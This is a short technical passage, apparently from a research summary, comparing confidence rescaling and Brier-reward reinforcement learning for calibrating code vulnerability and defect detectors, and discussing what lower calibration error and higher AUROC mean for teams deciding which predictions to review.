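Rescaling one vulnerability detector's confidence scores cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.129 to about 0.022. Its accuracy, averaged over different rates of handing over its least confident predictions, stayed at about 0.754. For one measure of uncertainty in a defect predictor, ECE fell from 0.72 to 0.001, but the measure was still less useful than simpler ones for choosing which predictions to accept.

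Reinforcement learning can change which answers receive high confidence, which adjusting the confidence scores with a rising curve can't do. Training with the Brier reward raised AUROC on unfamiliar questions from 0.50 to 0.68. A similar gain in a code reviewer would let a team check fewer verdicts without missing more defects. A lower ECE alone would only help the team predict the number of errors more accurately.
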